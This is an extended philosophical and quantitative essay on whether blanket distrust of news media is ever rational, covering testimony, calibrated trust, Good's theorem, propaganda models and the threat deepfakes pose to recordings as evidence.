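The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke compared beliefs taken on trust to fairy money, which looks like gold when someone receives it but turns to leaves when they try to use it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that nobody can get by without such beliefs. He begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to collect it for them all.

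The beliefs below are just as ordinary, and most people got them from published sources.

| Belief | What one person could check alone |
|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | A few smokers she knows, too few to rule out bad luck |
| A certain party won the last national election | The count at one polling station |
| The First World War began in 1914 | Dates on gravestones, which somebody else carved |
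| A manufacturer has recalled a batch of baby milk | One tin, if she has a laboratory |
| Parliament has changed the law on evictions | Whether a court evicts her |

Someone who distrusted everything she had ever read would lose her grounds for all of these beliefs. She might try to recover some by asking people she knows. Her doctor will tell her that smoking causes cancer, but he learned it from textbooks and journals, so believing him means trusting those publications at second hand.

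Experts also have to rely on what others tell them. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifespan of certain short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. A physicist who did all the work herself would not have finished in her lifetime, and other groups would have published better measurements long before she died.

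Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. If he relied only on himself, he says, he would end up with "crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". But laypeople can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. By that standard, they could often reasonably refuse to believe a government's account of its own war.

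The philosopher C. A. J. Coady goes further in *Testimony* (1992), arguing that testimony is as basic a source of knowledge as perception or memory. Followers of David Hume hold that people may rely on testimony because they have found that it usually matches the facts. Coady replies that nobody has checked nearly enough testimony to find this out. Many people, for example, have never seen a baby born, and few have examined how blood circulates.

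A nihilist could accept nearly all of this and say that people know much less than they think. Our dependence on public sources shows how much we would have to give up if he were right, but he could still be right. The better reply is that people do check some of these sources, often without meaning to. They see an eclipse begin at the minute the newspaper gave, or read a match report that gives the score they saw at the ground. If the nihilist says that these sources still don't give knowledge because they could have been wrong, then by the same standard he can't know anything from his own eyes and memory either. By any ordinary standard, some public sources give knowledge about some things. This still leaves doubt about reports that readers can't check, such as those from a distant war.

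### Using sources to discredit sources

Hardwig lists the claim that mass media threaten democracy among the things he believes without having the evidence. Most people who think the media have distorted history likewise accepted that claim on trust from journalists and historians, so blanket distrust seems to undermine itself.

The sceptic's best answer is that he can use a source without trusting it. A lawyer who catches a witness in a contradiction doesn't have to believe either version of the story. Likewise, if one newspaper reports an atrocity and another reports that it never happened, the sceptic can conclude that at least one of them is wrong without trusting either.

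His argument is valid, but it shows little about how accurate news sources are. Suppose two newspapers answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and contradict each other on 20. One of them must be right each time, so those questions produce 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. We can't tell from the contradictions whether the papers are right on the other 80 questions. If both are right on all of those, 180 of their 200 answers are correct (90%), but if both are wrong on all of them, only 20 are correct (10%). More generally, if they disagree on a fraction *d* of the questions, their average accuracy can be anywhere from *d*/2 to 1 − *d*/2. Contradiction alone would prove that they did no better on average than a coin toss only if they disagreed on every question.

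To show which newspaper is wrong when they disagree, or that they are also wrong when they agree, the sceptic needs some other source that he believes. Without one, he can say only that somebody was wrong about the incubator story, not that the story was a lie.

He might rely on his own experience instead, as Downes did when journalists described a world unlike the one he knew in eastern Ontario. This evidence is first-hand, so the objection doesn't apply. But it is evidence about how those journalists covered lives like his, and he can infer little from it about their reports from Kuwait.

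### Why doubt is rarely even

Hardly anyone doubts every report equally. Harris recalls that some people who rejected the footage of the 1969 Moon landing thought the film director Stanley Kubrick might have helped to fake it. They could not have checked that story either, so they were still relying on other people's word and had only switched sources.

People often decide whose word to trust out of loyalty. In *Trust in Government Redux*, the Harvard political scientist Pippa Norris (2022) cites polls in which about a third of Americans, and most Republicans, called Donald Trump honest and trustworthy, although fact checkers had counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims during his first term. Norris notes that his supporters may have sincerely misjudged him or credited him with honesty because they were already on his side. We can't tell from the polls which explanation is right.

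Selective doubt can do more harm than believing too much. Suppose a voter reads five reports that a minister took a bribe and five that she didn't, all from equally reliable sources. If he gives all ten the same weight, they cancel out. If he says that the media always lie but applies this only to the reports that accuse her, he will end up much surer of her innocence than the evidence justifies, while thinking that he is hard to fool.

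In a real society, telling people that all media lie gives them an excuse to reject whatever they dislike. A person who trusts a few sources can at least get unwelcome news from them. A defender of blanket distrust can reply that people trust selectively too, so they should doubt more evenly. That reply would be fair if the question were what an ideally consistent person should do, but the argument for blanket distrust is about what would happen to a real society.

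### Distrust that stops short of nihilism

Some defences of distrust survive these objections because their claims are weaker. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends people who refuse to change their minds when they can't answer an argument. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were just as persuasive but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong.

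Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with. This resembles the sceptic's use of contradictions, but Alexander draws a smaller conclusion. He distrusts his own judgement of clever arguments on subjects he knows little about, but he accepts what professors of archaeology say, which a nihilist would also have to reject.

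The policy protects whatever a person already believes, true or false. Alexander admits that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He also thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. So a society needs some of them, and needs other people to be willing to listen to them eventually.

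Norris defends a different kind of scepticism. WAPOR's *In Praise of Skepticism*, a summary of her lecture on her book of the same name, explains that sceptics predict an institution's behaviour from its record and the safeguards against dishonesty. Norris thinks cynics err by underestimating the institution and credulous people by overestimating it. Her sceptic practises what this report calls calibrated trust. Her view partly supports the advocates of distrust, because she thinks people commonly underestimate the dangers of trusting authorities too much.

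Her evidence suggests that scepticism depends on having trustworthy media. In 43 countries with free expression and alternative sources of information, people trusted their government more where experts rated it better run. In 35 countries without them, trust didn't rise with the quality of government, and people expressed the most trust in the most autocratic states, though some were probably afraid to answer honestly. Among the open societies, trust rose with the quality of government only in those with better-educated populations. A review of the book, also titled *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), objects to calling people in closed societies "credulous" when they have no independent information to check.

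Norris measured trust in governments, not in media, and comparisons between countries can't prove what caused the difference. But most citizens learn how their government is doing through media. If they gave no report any weight, they would lose that information, and their opinions would probably match the government's performance no better than opinions in a closed society do.

The oldest of these defences comes from the ancient Greek sceptics. Sextus Empiricus, their best-known surviving author, distinguished people who think they have found the truth, people who say nobody can find it, and sceptics, who keep looking. He would have put the epistemic nihilist in the second group. A sceptic in his sense weighs the arguments on each side against each other and suspends judgement when they seem equally strong. Meanwhile, he lives by how things appear to him and by his community's customs. He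 has to hear both sides before he can find them equal, whereas someone who practises blanket distrust has dismissed them in advance. Suspending judgement also differs from disbelief, because the sceptic doesn't conclude that a report is false.

Philosophers have recently debated whether this is the right response to fake news. Bernecker (2021), in *An epistemic defense of news abstinence*, holds that people may be justified in temporarily ignoring the news on one subject or from one source when fakes are common and genuine reports are hard to pick out. The Brazilian article *Contra as fake news* replies that they should suspend judgement instead of ignoring the news. The difference matters when better evidence arrives. If someone publishes satellite pictures of the crater left by an explosion at a hospital, a reader who skipped the story may not even notice them, while one who suspended judgement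 will understand why the pictures matter because she knows that two armies blame each other.

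## When ignoring the media beats believing it

A reader who suspends judgement on a report may still have to act before better evidence arrives. Whether she is better off ignoring the report depends on how often such reports appear when nothing has happened and how much her mistakes harm her.

### How much a video can prove

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that videos carry less information now that deepfakes are cheap. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trusted video partly because faking it took so much time and money.

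Fallis takes his idea of information from his fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* sets out Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information when it changes the probability of some state of the world. An older account by Fred Dretske required the signal to make that state certain. By Dretske's standard, hardly any video would be informative, since people have always been able to stage or edit footage. Skyrms's standard allows for degrees, so easy fakery can reduce the information a video carries without eliminating it.

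Suppose a family lives below a dam. After a night of heavy rain, they think there is a 0.2 chance that it has burst. If it has, there is a 0.5 chance that footage of the disaster will reach them. They might also see such footage when the dam is intact, because someone has faked it or reposted an old flood. Call the chance of that *f*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives their belief after they see the footage:

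(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *f*)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the footage is if the dam has burst than if it hasn't. Here it is 0.5 divided by *f*.

| Chance of footage if the dam is intact (*f*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing footage | Belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

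In the bottom row, the family is as likely to see footage of a burst when the dam is intact as when it has burst, so neither seeing footage nor seeing none should change how worried they are. If *f* were higher, as it might be when an enemy wants to start a panic, footage should make them slightly *less* worried.

The quality of fakes affects how good footage is as evidence only by changing *f*. If anyone could fake a burst dam perfectly but nobody bothered, *f* would stay low and footage of a burst dam would remain good evidence. Whether Fallis is right that videos "now carry less information about the events that they depict" therefore depends partly on what forgers choose to fake, and the claim can be true of war footage but false of footage of burst dams.

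### Good's theorem

The family has to decide whether to leave. Suppose leaving causes them 3 units of trouble whether or not the dam has burst, and staying causes 10 if it has and none if it hasn't. Without footage, the expected trouble from staying is 2 (0.2 × 10), so they should stay. They should leave only if they think the chance of a burst is above 0.3.

A credulous family leaves whenever it sees footage, and stays otherwise. A family that practises blanket distrust always stays. A calibrated family works out its new belief and acts on that. Their average losses are:

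| *f* | Credulous | Blanket distrust | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The distrustful family starts to do better than the credulous one when *f* passes about 0.29. At that point the calibrated family also stops acting on footage, so it never does worse than either of the others. It does better than both when sources differ. Suppose half the footage that might reach the families would come from a careful news agency (*f* = 0.01) and half from anonymous accounts (*f* = 0.5), and they can tell which is which. On average, the credulous family loses 1.91, the distrustful family loses 2.00, and the calibrated family, which acts only on the agency's footage, loses 1.66.

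The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. If an observation is free, making it and acting on the result is, on average, at least as good as acting without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published hers in 1931.

To prove this, let *V(j, k)* be the value of act *j* when the observation has result *k*, multiplied by the chance of that result. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result, so her expected value is the sum over *k* of the largest *V(j, k)*. If she doesn't look, she must choose one act for all results, so her expected value is the largest sum of *V(j, k)* over *k*. A sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, so looking never lowers her expected value, and it raises it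 unless the same act would be best whatever she saw.

Good also applied the theorem to evidence a person already has, by treating a look through her own records as another observation, so it covers someone who has seen a clip and wonders whether to disregard it. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as blurred footage that may or may not show the right dam.

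Blanket distrust can be better than believing everything, but it can't be better than calibrated trust as long as Good's assumptions hold. Those assumptions are that a person revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, chooses whatever has the highest expected value, and can get the evidence without spending money, time or effort.

### Costly checks and misjudged sources

Finding and weighing evidence always takes some effort. When *f* is 0.1, footage saves the family 0.46 units on average, so they should ignore it if the effort outweighs that saving. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes the received view among Bayesians, which is that all apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden burden of this kind, and that people should simply weigh it against the benefit.

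Online videos can take a lot of effort to check. Hany Farid is confident that he can work out whether almost any clip is AI-made, but each investigation takes time, according to a *New York Times* profile that the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) reposted. The half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds, and Farid says that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". If a leading expert is too slow, ordinary viewers have good reason to skip most clips from accounts they don't know. But the family below the dam can read the water authority's website in a few seconds. One agency can also check a clip once for millions of readers, who save that effort only if they trust the agency.

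Misjudged reliability is a more serious problem for calibrated trust. By Good's theorem, looking is best according to the person's *own* estimates, which may be wrong. If the family thinks *f* is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, they expect to lose 1.54 but lose 2.50, and they would have done better to ignore all footage. The opposite mistake also increases their loss. If they think *f* is 0.5 when it is 0.01, they lose 2.00 instead of 1.32.

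They don't need a precise estimate, though. An error matters only if it puts their estimate of *f* on the wrong side of 0.29. Someone who estimates *f* at 0.25 when it is really 0.1 is badly calibrated but still makes the right decision.

Advocates of distrust say that audiences can't tell good sources from bad ones at all. Suppose the family can't tell the news agency from the anonymous accounts. If each supplies half the footage, *f* averages about 0.26 and the family should still act on what they see. If the anonymous accounts supply three quarters, *f* averages 0.38 and the calibrated response is to ignore all footage, including the agency's. Even then, the family would do much better if they learned to recognise the agency.

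Sometimes people can't put a precise number on a source's reliability. If a family knows only that *f* lies between 0.01 and 0.5, seeing the footage would turn its definite belief of 0.2 into a range from 0.2 to 0.93. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to people with such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. So it may be reasonable to avoid some evidence from a source whose reliability is unknown. This does little to support distrusting all media, since people know at least roughly how reliable many sources are.

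### Counting the reports that people accept

The dam is a single decision. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), modelled a whole supply of news. They simulated 1,000 people, a few of whom saw a great deal of news and most of whom saw little, and scored the result:

score = (1 − *m*) × (share of reliable news accepted) − *m* × (share of misinformation accepted)

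Here *m* is the share of all news that is misinformation, which the researchers set at 0.05. They assumed that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, based on experiments in which people judged true and fake news. The score is then 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.555. A public that distrusted all news would score 0, because it would accept nothing.

A public that believed everything would score 0.90, better than the ordinary public. Misinformation is so rare in this model that people lose far more by rejecting reliable news than by accepting falsehoods.

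Acerbi and his colleagues wanted to know which problem deserves more effort. They report that ending all belief in misinformation would raise the score by as much as getting people to accept one percentage point more of the reliable news. Their formula actually gives about 1.6 points, because ending belief in misinformation adds 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, while each extra point of acceptance adds 0.0095. A one-point rise would raise the score more only if misinformation made up less than about 3.2% of news. Their conclusion still holds, because 1.6 points is also a small change, although they admit that raising trust in good sources is a "daunting task".

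The score treats one false belief as exactly as bad as one true belief is good. To drop that assumption, let *c* be the harm of a false belief divided by the benefit of a true one. Ordinary people break even with blanket distrust when (1 − *m*) × 0.6 = *c* × *m* × 0.3, and solving for *m* gives:

*m* = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3*c*)

The table shows how much of the news would have to be misinformation before people were better off believing none of it. It compares ordinary people with someone who believes everything and with the wary reader described earlier, who accepts 70% of true reports and 10% of false ones.

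| Harm of a false belief relative to the benefit of a true one (*c*) | Believes everything | Ordinary | Wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 88% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 41% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 7% |

So the case for blanket distrust depends heavily on *c*. With misinformation at 5%, a false belief would have to do 38 times as much harm as a true one does good for ordinary people to be better off believing nothing. People who are better at telling true reports from false ones can benefit from the media even when much more of it is misinformation.

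*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) illustrates the same trade-off with insects visiting flowers, some of which are mimics without pollen. If the mimics are carnivorous, a few may be enough to make insects stop visiting that kind of flower. If a wasted visit does little harm but missing a real flower does a lot, insects can be better off visiting even when most of the flowers are fake.

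Acerbi and his colleagues doubt that *c* is large, arguing that a reliable report could counter every piece of misinformation, and that accepting the correction would then do as much good as accepting the falsehood did harm. But someone who believes a lie and later believes the correction ends up where she would have been if she had believed neither, except that she may have acted on the lie in the meantime. The correction to the incubator story came after the bombing of Iraq had begun. For trust to beat distrust, people need reliable news that is useful in its own right, such as a flood warning or a product recall.

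They also cite evidence that most misinformation has little effect on people. That may well be true of typical items, but *c* depends on the average harm, and a single lie that helps to start a war could do more harm than thousands of trivial ones. The value of true reports also varies. Most football results are useless, but one warning can save a town. Nobody has measured *c*, and it probably varies a lot between subjects.

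### How much of the news is false

The 5% estimate rests on studies published between 2018 and 2021, before AI could make convincing video cheaply. In these studies, misinformation made up between 0.7% and 6% of Americans' online news, about 1% of Germans' and 4–5% of French people's. The studies covered rich countries, and the researchers warn that misinformation may be more common elsewhere.

Most of the studies also classified whole outlets rather than individual stories. They counted everything from a source with a record of fake or extremely partisan news as misinformation, and everything from other sources as reliable. They left out private group chats, memes and people's own posts. This method would count the *New York Times* report on Iraq's aluminium tubes as reliable news. An advocate of distrust could fairly object that the model excludes by assumption the mistakes that worry her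 most.

There seems to be no comparable survey of people's news from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent figure is in Joseph O'Leary's *What's the harm?* (Full Fact, 2026), which reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact checks. Full Fact and the University of Westminster also analysed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items, which people had seen tens of millions of times. But fact checkers pick claims that look doubtful and important, so their caseload shows what kinds of falsehood are spreading, not how much of the news is false.

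Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake, which CBS News reported in October 2026, is ten times the older figure of 5%. It is compatible with Full Fact's quarter because he was estimating a share of what people see, whereas Full Fact's figure is a share of suspicious claims, and because a fake can be a staged or mislabelled clip with no AI in it. It is also compatible with the 5%, since widely viewed content includes jokes, adverts and dancing animals as well as news. Mistaking an AI-made kitten for a real one does a viewer little harm.

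Even if half of the news in their social media feeds really were false, ordinary people would score 0.15 with *c* at 1, slightly better than if they believed nothing. They would do worse than if they believed nothing once a false belief did more than twice as much harm as a true one did good.

Even then, the right response would be to distrust only the feed. If *c* is 10, someone who gets half her news from such a feed and half from outlets where 5% is false scores −0.39 when she treats both in the ordinary way. She would do better to believe nothing, which scores 0, but better still to ignore only the feed, which scores 0.21.

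The model also assumes that misinformation spreads by being believed. In an appendix by Acerbi and colleagues, each reliable item someone accepts slightly lowers the share of misinformation, and each false item someone accepts raises it. Reliable news took over completely when the two effects were equally strong and when false items had ten times the effect. Misinformation usually took over when false items had a hundred times the effect, which the researchers consider unrealistic. But a person with a video generator can flood a feed whether or not anyone believed his last clip, so by late 2026 the share of misinformation could rise in a way the model leaves out.

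### Whether disbelief discourages lying

These calculations hold the amount of lying fixed. But liars may lie less when fewer people believe them, and this is the best argument for distrust. A liar gains from the people who believe him, but producing a lie takes resources, so if few enough people believe it, the lie is not worth telling. A distrustful public might therefore protect even its credulous members.

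One obstacle is that lies have become so cheap to produce. If a fake video that used to cost $10,000 now costs $1.20, a forger can break even with about one believer for every 8,000 he used to need. Another is that honest reporters also need people to believe them, so blanket distrust would take away their reward along with the liars', and sending someone to a war costs far more than making up a story about it. To discourage lies without discouraging honest reporting, audiences have to believe honest sources more than dishonest ones.

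Scepticism can help in this way if the sceptic is still open to evidence. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) models someone who wants to convince an audience that one thing causes another. The two are correlated in the data, but they would also be correlated if the cause ran the other way. A credulous audience accepts the claim if at least one explanation that fits the data supports it, while a sceptical audience accepts it only if every such explanation does. The persuader therefore has to give sceptics data that rule out the alternatives. An audience that would reject the claim whatever he showed them would give him no reason to produce better data.

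Sceptics don't necessarily hear fewer lies, either. In *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive* (2018), the political scientist Andrew Little gives the example of a spokesman who rates a president out of ten and always adds three points to his real opinion. Listeners know this and subtract three. If he thinks the president deserves a five, he says eight and they conclude five. Nobody is fooled, but he has to keep lying, despite the downsides, because if he honestly said five they would conclude two. Little notes that an essay by Carlo Horz, published alongside his in the Comparative Politics Newsletter, puts more emphasis on when propaganda can work.

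Little's *Propaganda and credulity* (2017) works out what happens when only some people are fooled. A government exaggerates how well it is performing. A fraction ε of citizens believe it completely, and the rest know how much it exaggerates. Everyone wants to support a government that performs well, but also wants to behave like everyone else, and λ (between 0 and 1) is the weight they put on fitting in. The informed citizens then act as if they believed this fraction of the exaggeration:

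λε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))

If a quarter of citizens are credulous and λ is 0.75, informed citizens act on about 43% of the exaggeration. Averaged over everyone, citizens behave as if they believed 57% of it, although three quarters of them believe none of it. If λ is 0.95, the informed citizens act on 83% of it. λ is probably higher in authoritarian countries, Little suggests, where people who don't follow the party line risk punishment. Private disbelief may not weaken propaganda much there.

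The government in this model also doesn't lie less when its citizens are harder to fool. If credulous citizens believe it completely, it exaggerates by the same amount however many of them there are. If they are slightly suspicious, it usually exaggerates more when there are fewer of them. Slightly suspicious people doubt a big exaggeration more than a small one, so a government that depends on them has a reason to hold back. A government facing only well-informed citizens, who expect it to exaggerate anyway, has no such reason.

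No citizen in Little's model distrusts everything. The informed ones subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth from what is left, which is calibrated trust. This takes more knowledge than most people have. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) models a government and its opponents who both try to influence citizens. According to the paper, people could discount the messages correctly only if they knew how each side chose its propaganda. The model assumes that they take messages at face value instead, and even modest propaganda then changes what they do.

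If every citizen in Little's model ignored the government's claims completely, the government would gain nothing by lying and would stop. This is the strongest version of the strategic argument. But the government's claims would then be true, and any citizen who started listening again would learn something useful and lose nothing. Once enough citizens did, the government would benefit from lying again. Blanket distrust can therefore end lying only if people keep ignoring a source after it has become reliable.

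Many liars don't need anyone to believe them. The teenagers in North Macedonia who published false stories about Hillary Clinton in 2016 wanted advertising money, which they earned from clicks whether or not readers believed the stories. Little adds that authoritarian leaders may tell absurd lies to see which subordinates will repeat them. The leaders can learn this even if nobody believes the lies.

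Real audiences also don't doubt everyone equally, and liars can take advantage of that. In the experiments in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), people who wanted to seem truthful sometimes sent false information because they expected it to suit the receiver's politics. The receivers didn't see through this. *Rethinking Propaganda* (Shirikov, 2022) reports two randomised experiments in Russia in which government supporters trusted reports from state media more than reports from independent media. Shirikov argues that state media earn this trust by telling supporters what fits their identity, which also makes them sceptical of independent outlets. Because of that scepticism, the government gains more from lying.

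*A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) suggests that even consistent suspicion can fail. Its simulated agents judged whether a statement was a lie by how far it departed from their existing beliefs, and they kept adjusting how large a gap they considered suspicious. One agent repeatedly praised its own honesty to others who heard from nobody else. The wary agents trusted it less at first, but after five rounds they had heard so many extreme claims that such claims no longer stood out, and they began to believe them. The agent that was most sceptical at the start had seen the widest gaps, so its standards shifted most and it became the easiest to persuade. The simulation can't show that people behave the same way, and an agent that ignored every message would have been safe. But the wary agents failed because they could compare the propaganda only with their own beliefs, and people who reject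 all other sources are in much the same position.

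## Whether convincing fakes end the use of recordings as evidence

Real people, unlike the agents in that simulation, can sometimes check a boast against a recording. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that this possibility has helped keep speakers honest for longer than anyone alive can remember, and that convincing fakes could end it.

### How recordings keep speakers honest

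People can usually rely on what others tell them, partly because speakers who are caught lying lose their reputations. Recordings make it more likely that they will be caught. In 1974 President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial in public. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he soon resigned.

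Recordings also help when witnesses are honest but confused. Witnesses to the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963 disagreed about the shots, and a home film by Abraham Zapruder let investigators fit the accounts into one sequence. The film may also have misled them. The journalist Max Holland thinks that the first shot came before Zapruder started filming, and that the investigators were wrong to look for all three shots in the film.

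Rini thinks recordings matter even more because they deter people from lying. Anyone describing a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it, which gives even a dishonest person a reason to be accurate. After President Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations. He had none, and many observers then found Comey more credible, since a man who remembered Nixon's tapes would hardly have risked lying about a talk in the president's office. This pressure applies mainly to public events, because few people expect to be recorded at home.

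Deepfakes threaten both functions. Rini imagines a politician who says something disgraceful in a video interview and then claims that an impostor used a deepfake. Experts argue for weeks about lip movements, and the public splits along party lines. Even if most people reach the right answer, they have learned that someone can reasonably dispute a recording. After several such episodes, recordings no longer settle arguments. As speakers notice this, they become less careful, and eventually people have little reason to trust what strangers tell them.

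Nobody has to believe a fake for this to happen. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that deepfakes are not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. Even if he is right, Rini could be too, because in her account the damage comes from doubt about genuine recordings.

The least certain step in the argument is the claim that people will speak less carefully once recordings can be doubted. Rini suspects that people give less false testimony than they did before recordings became common, but she has no measurement of this. If recordings made people only slightly more honest, losing them as evidence would do little damage to honesty. People who lied would still risk being exposed by other witnesses, letters and bank statements.

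### Why altered photographs did less damage

One objection is that anyone with Photoshop has been able to alter photographs since 1990, and testimony has survived. Rini answers that people could check a doubtful photograph against video. In 2019 a picture circulated that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, and a journalist looked for video to find out what had happened. If people come to doubt video as well, they will have no better kind of recording to check it against.

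She also points out that a forger with AI can respond to a challenge almost at once. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that none of the many cameras present had caught it. Reporters then found two videos that showed it from different angles. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked two matching ones so quickly.

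Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that an official hit a protester, and that a clip from an unknown account is twice as likely to appear if he did. One clip raises her belief to 0.33, and three clips from unconnected people raise it to 0.67. But if a forger who made one clip would certainly have made three, and she can't rule out that all three are his, the three may be no stronger evidence than one, and she should stay near 0.33. Fakes that are easy to make therefore weaken each clip and also make it harder to combine them, unless she can establish that the people who filmed them are unconnected.

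### Whether recordings ever stood on their own

Rini says that looking at a recording has been more like seeing an event than hearing about it. In Berlin she saw an 1857 painting by Leo von Klenze of a temple in Sicily that she had visited, and something about it seemed wrong. A photograph confirmed this by showing that the painter's view was impossible. A painting is only as reliable as its painter, and she fears the same will become true of recordings.

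In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) thinks this contrast is mistaken. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on people having designed, made and maintained it properly, even though she isn't taking any particular person's word. In the same way, someone who believes a news photograph depends on a profession that punishes faking. On this view, deepfakes make recordings less reliable, as Fallis also argues, but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

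Habgood-Coote supports this with a history of fakes that goes back almost to the start of photography. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in which the ghosts of dead relatives seemed to float nearby. After his trial in 1869, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert hired actors to pose as members of the Paris Commune, the city's defeated revolutionary government, pasted real Communards' heads onto them, and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's crimes. Some films of naval battles in the 1898 Spanish-American War used toy boats.

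American newspapers used to alter photographs routinely. Reporters also invented details in their stories, and "faking" was a neutral word for this until the late 1890s. By then journalists had begun to see themselves as a profession committed to facts, and the word became an insult. Newspaper photographers later took the same view, and documentary photography eventually came to treat manipulation as misconduct. Habgood-Coote would like a similar change now. He suggests shaming people who pass off deepfakes as real, demonetizing deepfake pornography, and taking down forums and free tools for making it. He thinks this might work better than paying for expensive detectors.

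This history is good evidence that people can keep learning from recordings when fakes are common, but weaker evidence that norms will control the people who make fakes today. A newspaper photographer could be fired for faking a picture, but someone posting anonymously may have nothing to lose. Diamantis and colleagues add that people can't enforce a norm against fakes they can't detect. Habgood-Coote's argument also relied on convincing deepfakes being hard to make, citing a clumsy 2022 video of Ukraine's president in which his head sat off-centre on his neck. That was a fair description of the technology at the time, but it is now out of date.

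*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, by Atencia-Linares and Artiga, offers a more general explanation of why recordings might stay reliable. According to *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, they think photographs are protected in much the same way as animals' warning signals are protected from mimics. In their view, fakes take resources to produce, people punish harmful fakes while tolerating harmless ones, and the people who make and view photographs often share an interest in the photographs being informative.

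By late 2026 these protections were very uneven. The expense of making a fake protected viewers much less than it used to. Punishment requires knowing who made the fake. A news agency and its subscribers share an interest in accurate footage, but two armies at war do not. The argument works well for footage from publishers whom people can identify and hold responsible, and much less well for clips of unknown origin.

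Harris suggests that viewers rely on sources that vouch for their footage. He doesn't see this as a new problem, because viewers have always had to decide which sources to trust. A forger can make a video of a CNN presenter introducing a false report, but can't easily get it onto CNN's own channel, so viewers can check there. The new burden falls on publishers, who can rely on what their own staff film but have to decide what to do with other footage. According to Cavedon-Taylor, Harris thinks they may have to use outside footage less often.

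Citing Harris, Habgood-Coote also doubts that recordings are needed to keep witnesses honest. People can compare several witnesses' accounts, so video could become just one more account without disaster. That is true where there are several witnesses, but when a police officer and the man he arrested are the only people who were there, a recording may be the only way to decide between their accounts.

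Harris argues that a sexual deepfake of a well-known woman can seriously harm her even if viewers know it is fake. They may start to associate her with sex, which can damage her career. More distrust of media wouldn't protect her from that.

### What video gave that text did not

Decaeneus expects people to judge video by its source, as they already judge text. Diamantis and two colleagues also compare video to text. People could once expect a stranger to do his best to answer a question. Then internet trolls began to publish falsehoods without harming their own reputations, and readers learned to ask who had written something and why. Diamantis and colleagues expect viewers to learn the same habits, which they think will make people better at judging evidence.

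The comparison holds for publishers, since a reader who trusts a newspaper's words can trust its footage for the same reasons, but it leaves out what video did for people with no reputation. An unknown person's video could be strong evidence even though her written accusation would be weak, because the video's value depended mostly on the camera rather than on her honesty. The philosopher Richard Moran, whom Cavedon-Taylor quotes, observes that a photograph keeps its value as evidence even if the photographer isn't presenting it as a true record. It can also show things in the background that she never noticed.

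The murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020 is the best-known example. The police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, then 17, had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck for about nine minutes, and she posted the video online. A jury convicted the officer of murder the following year. If she had only written down what she saw, many people would probably have believed the police.

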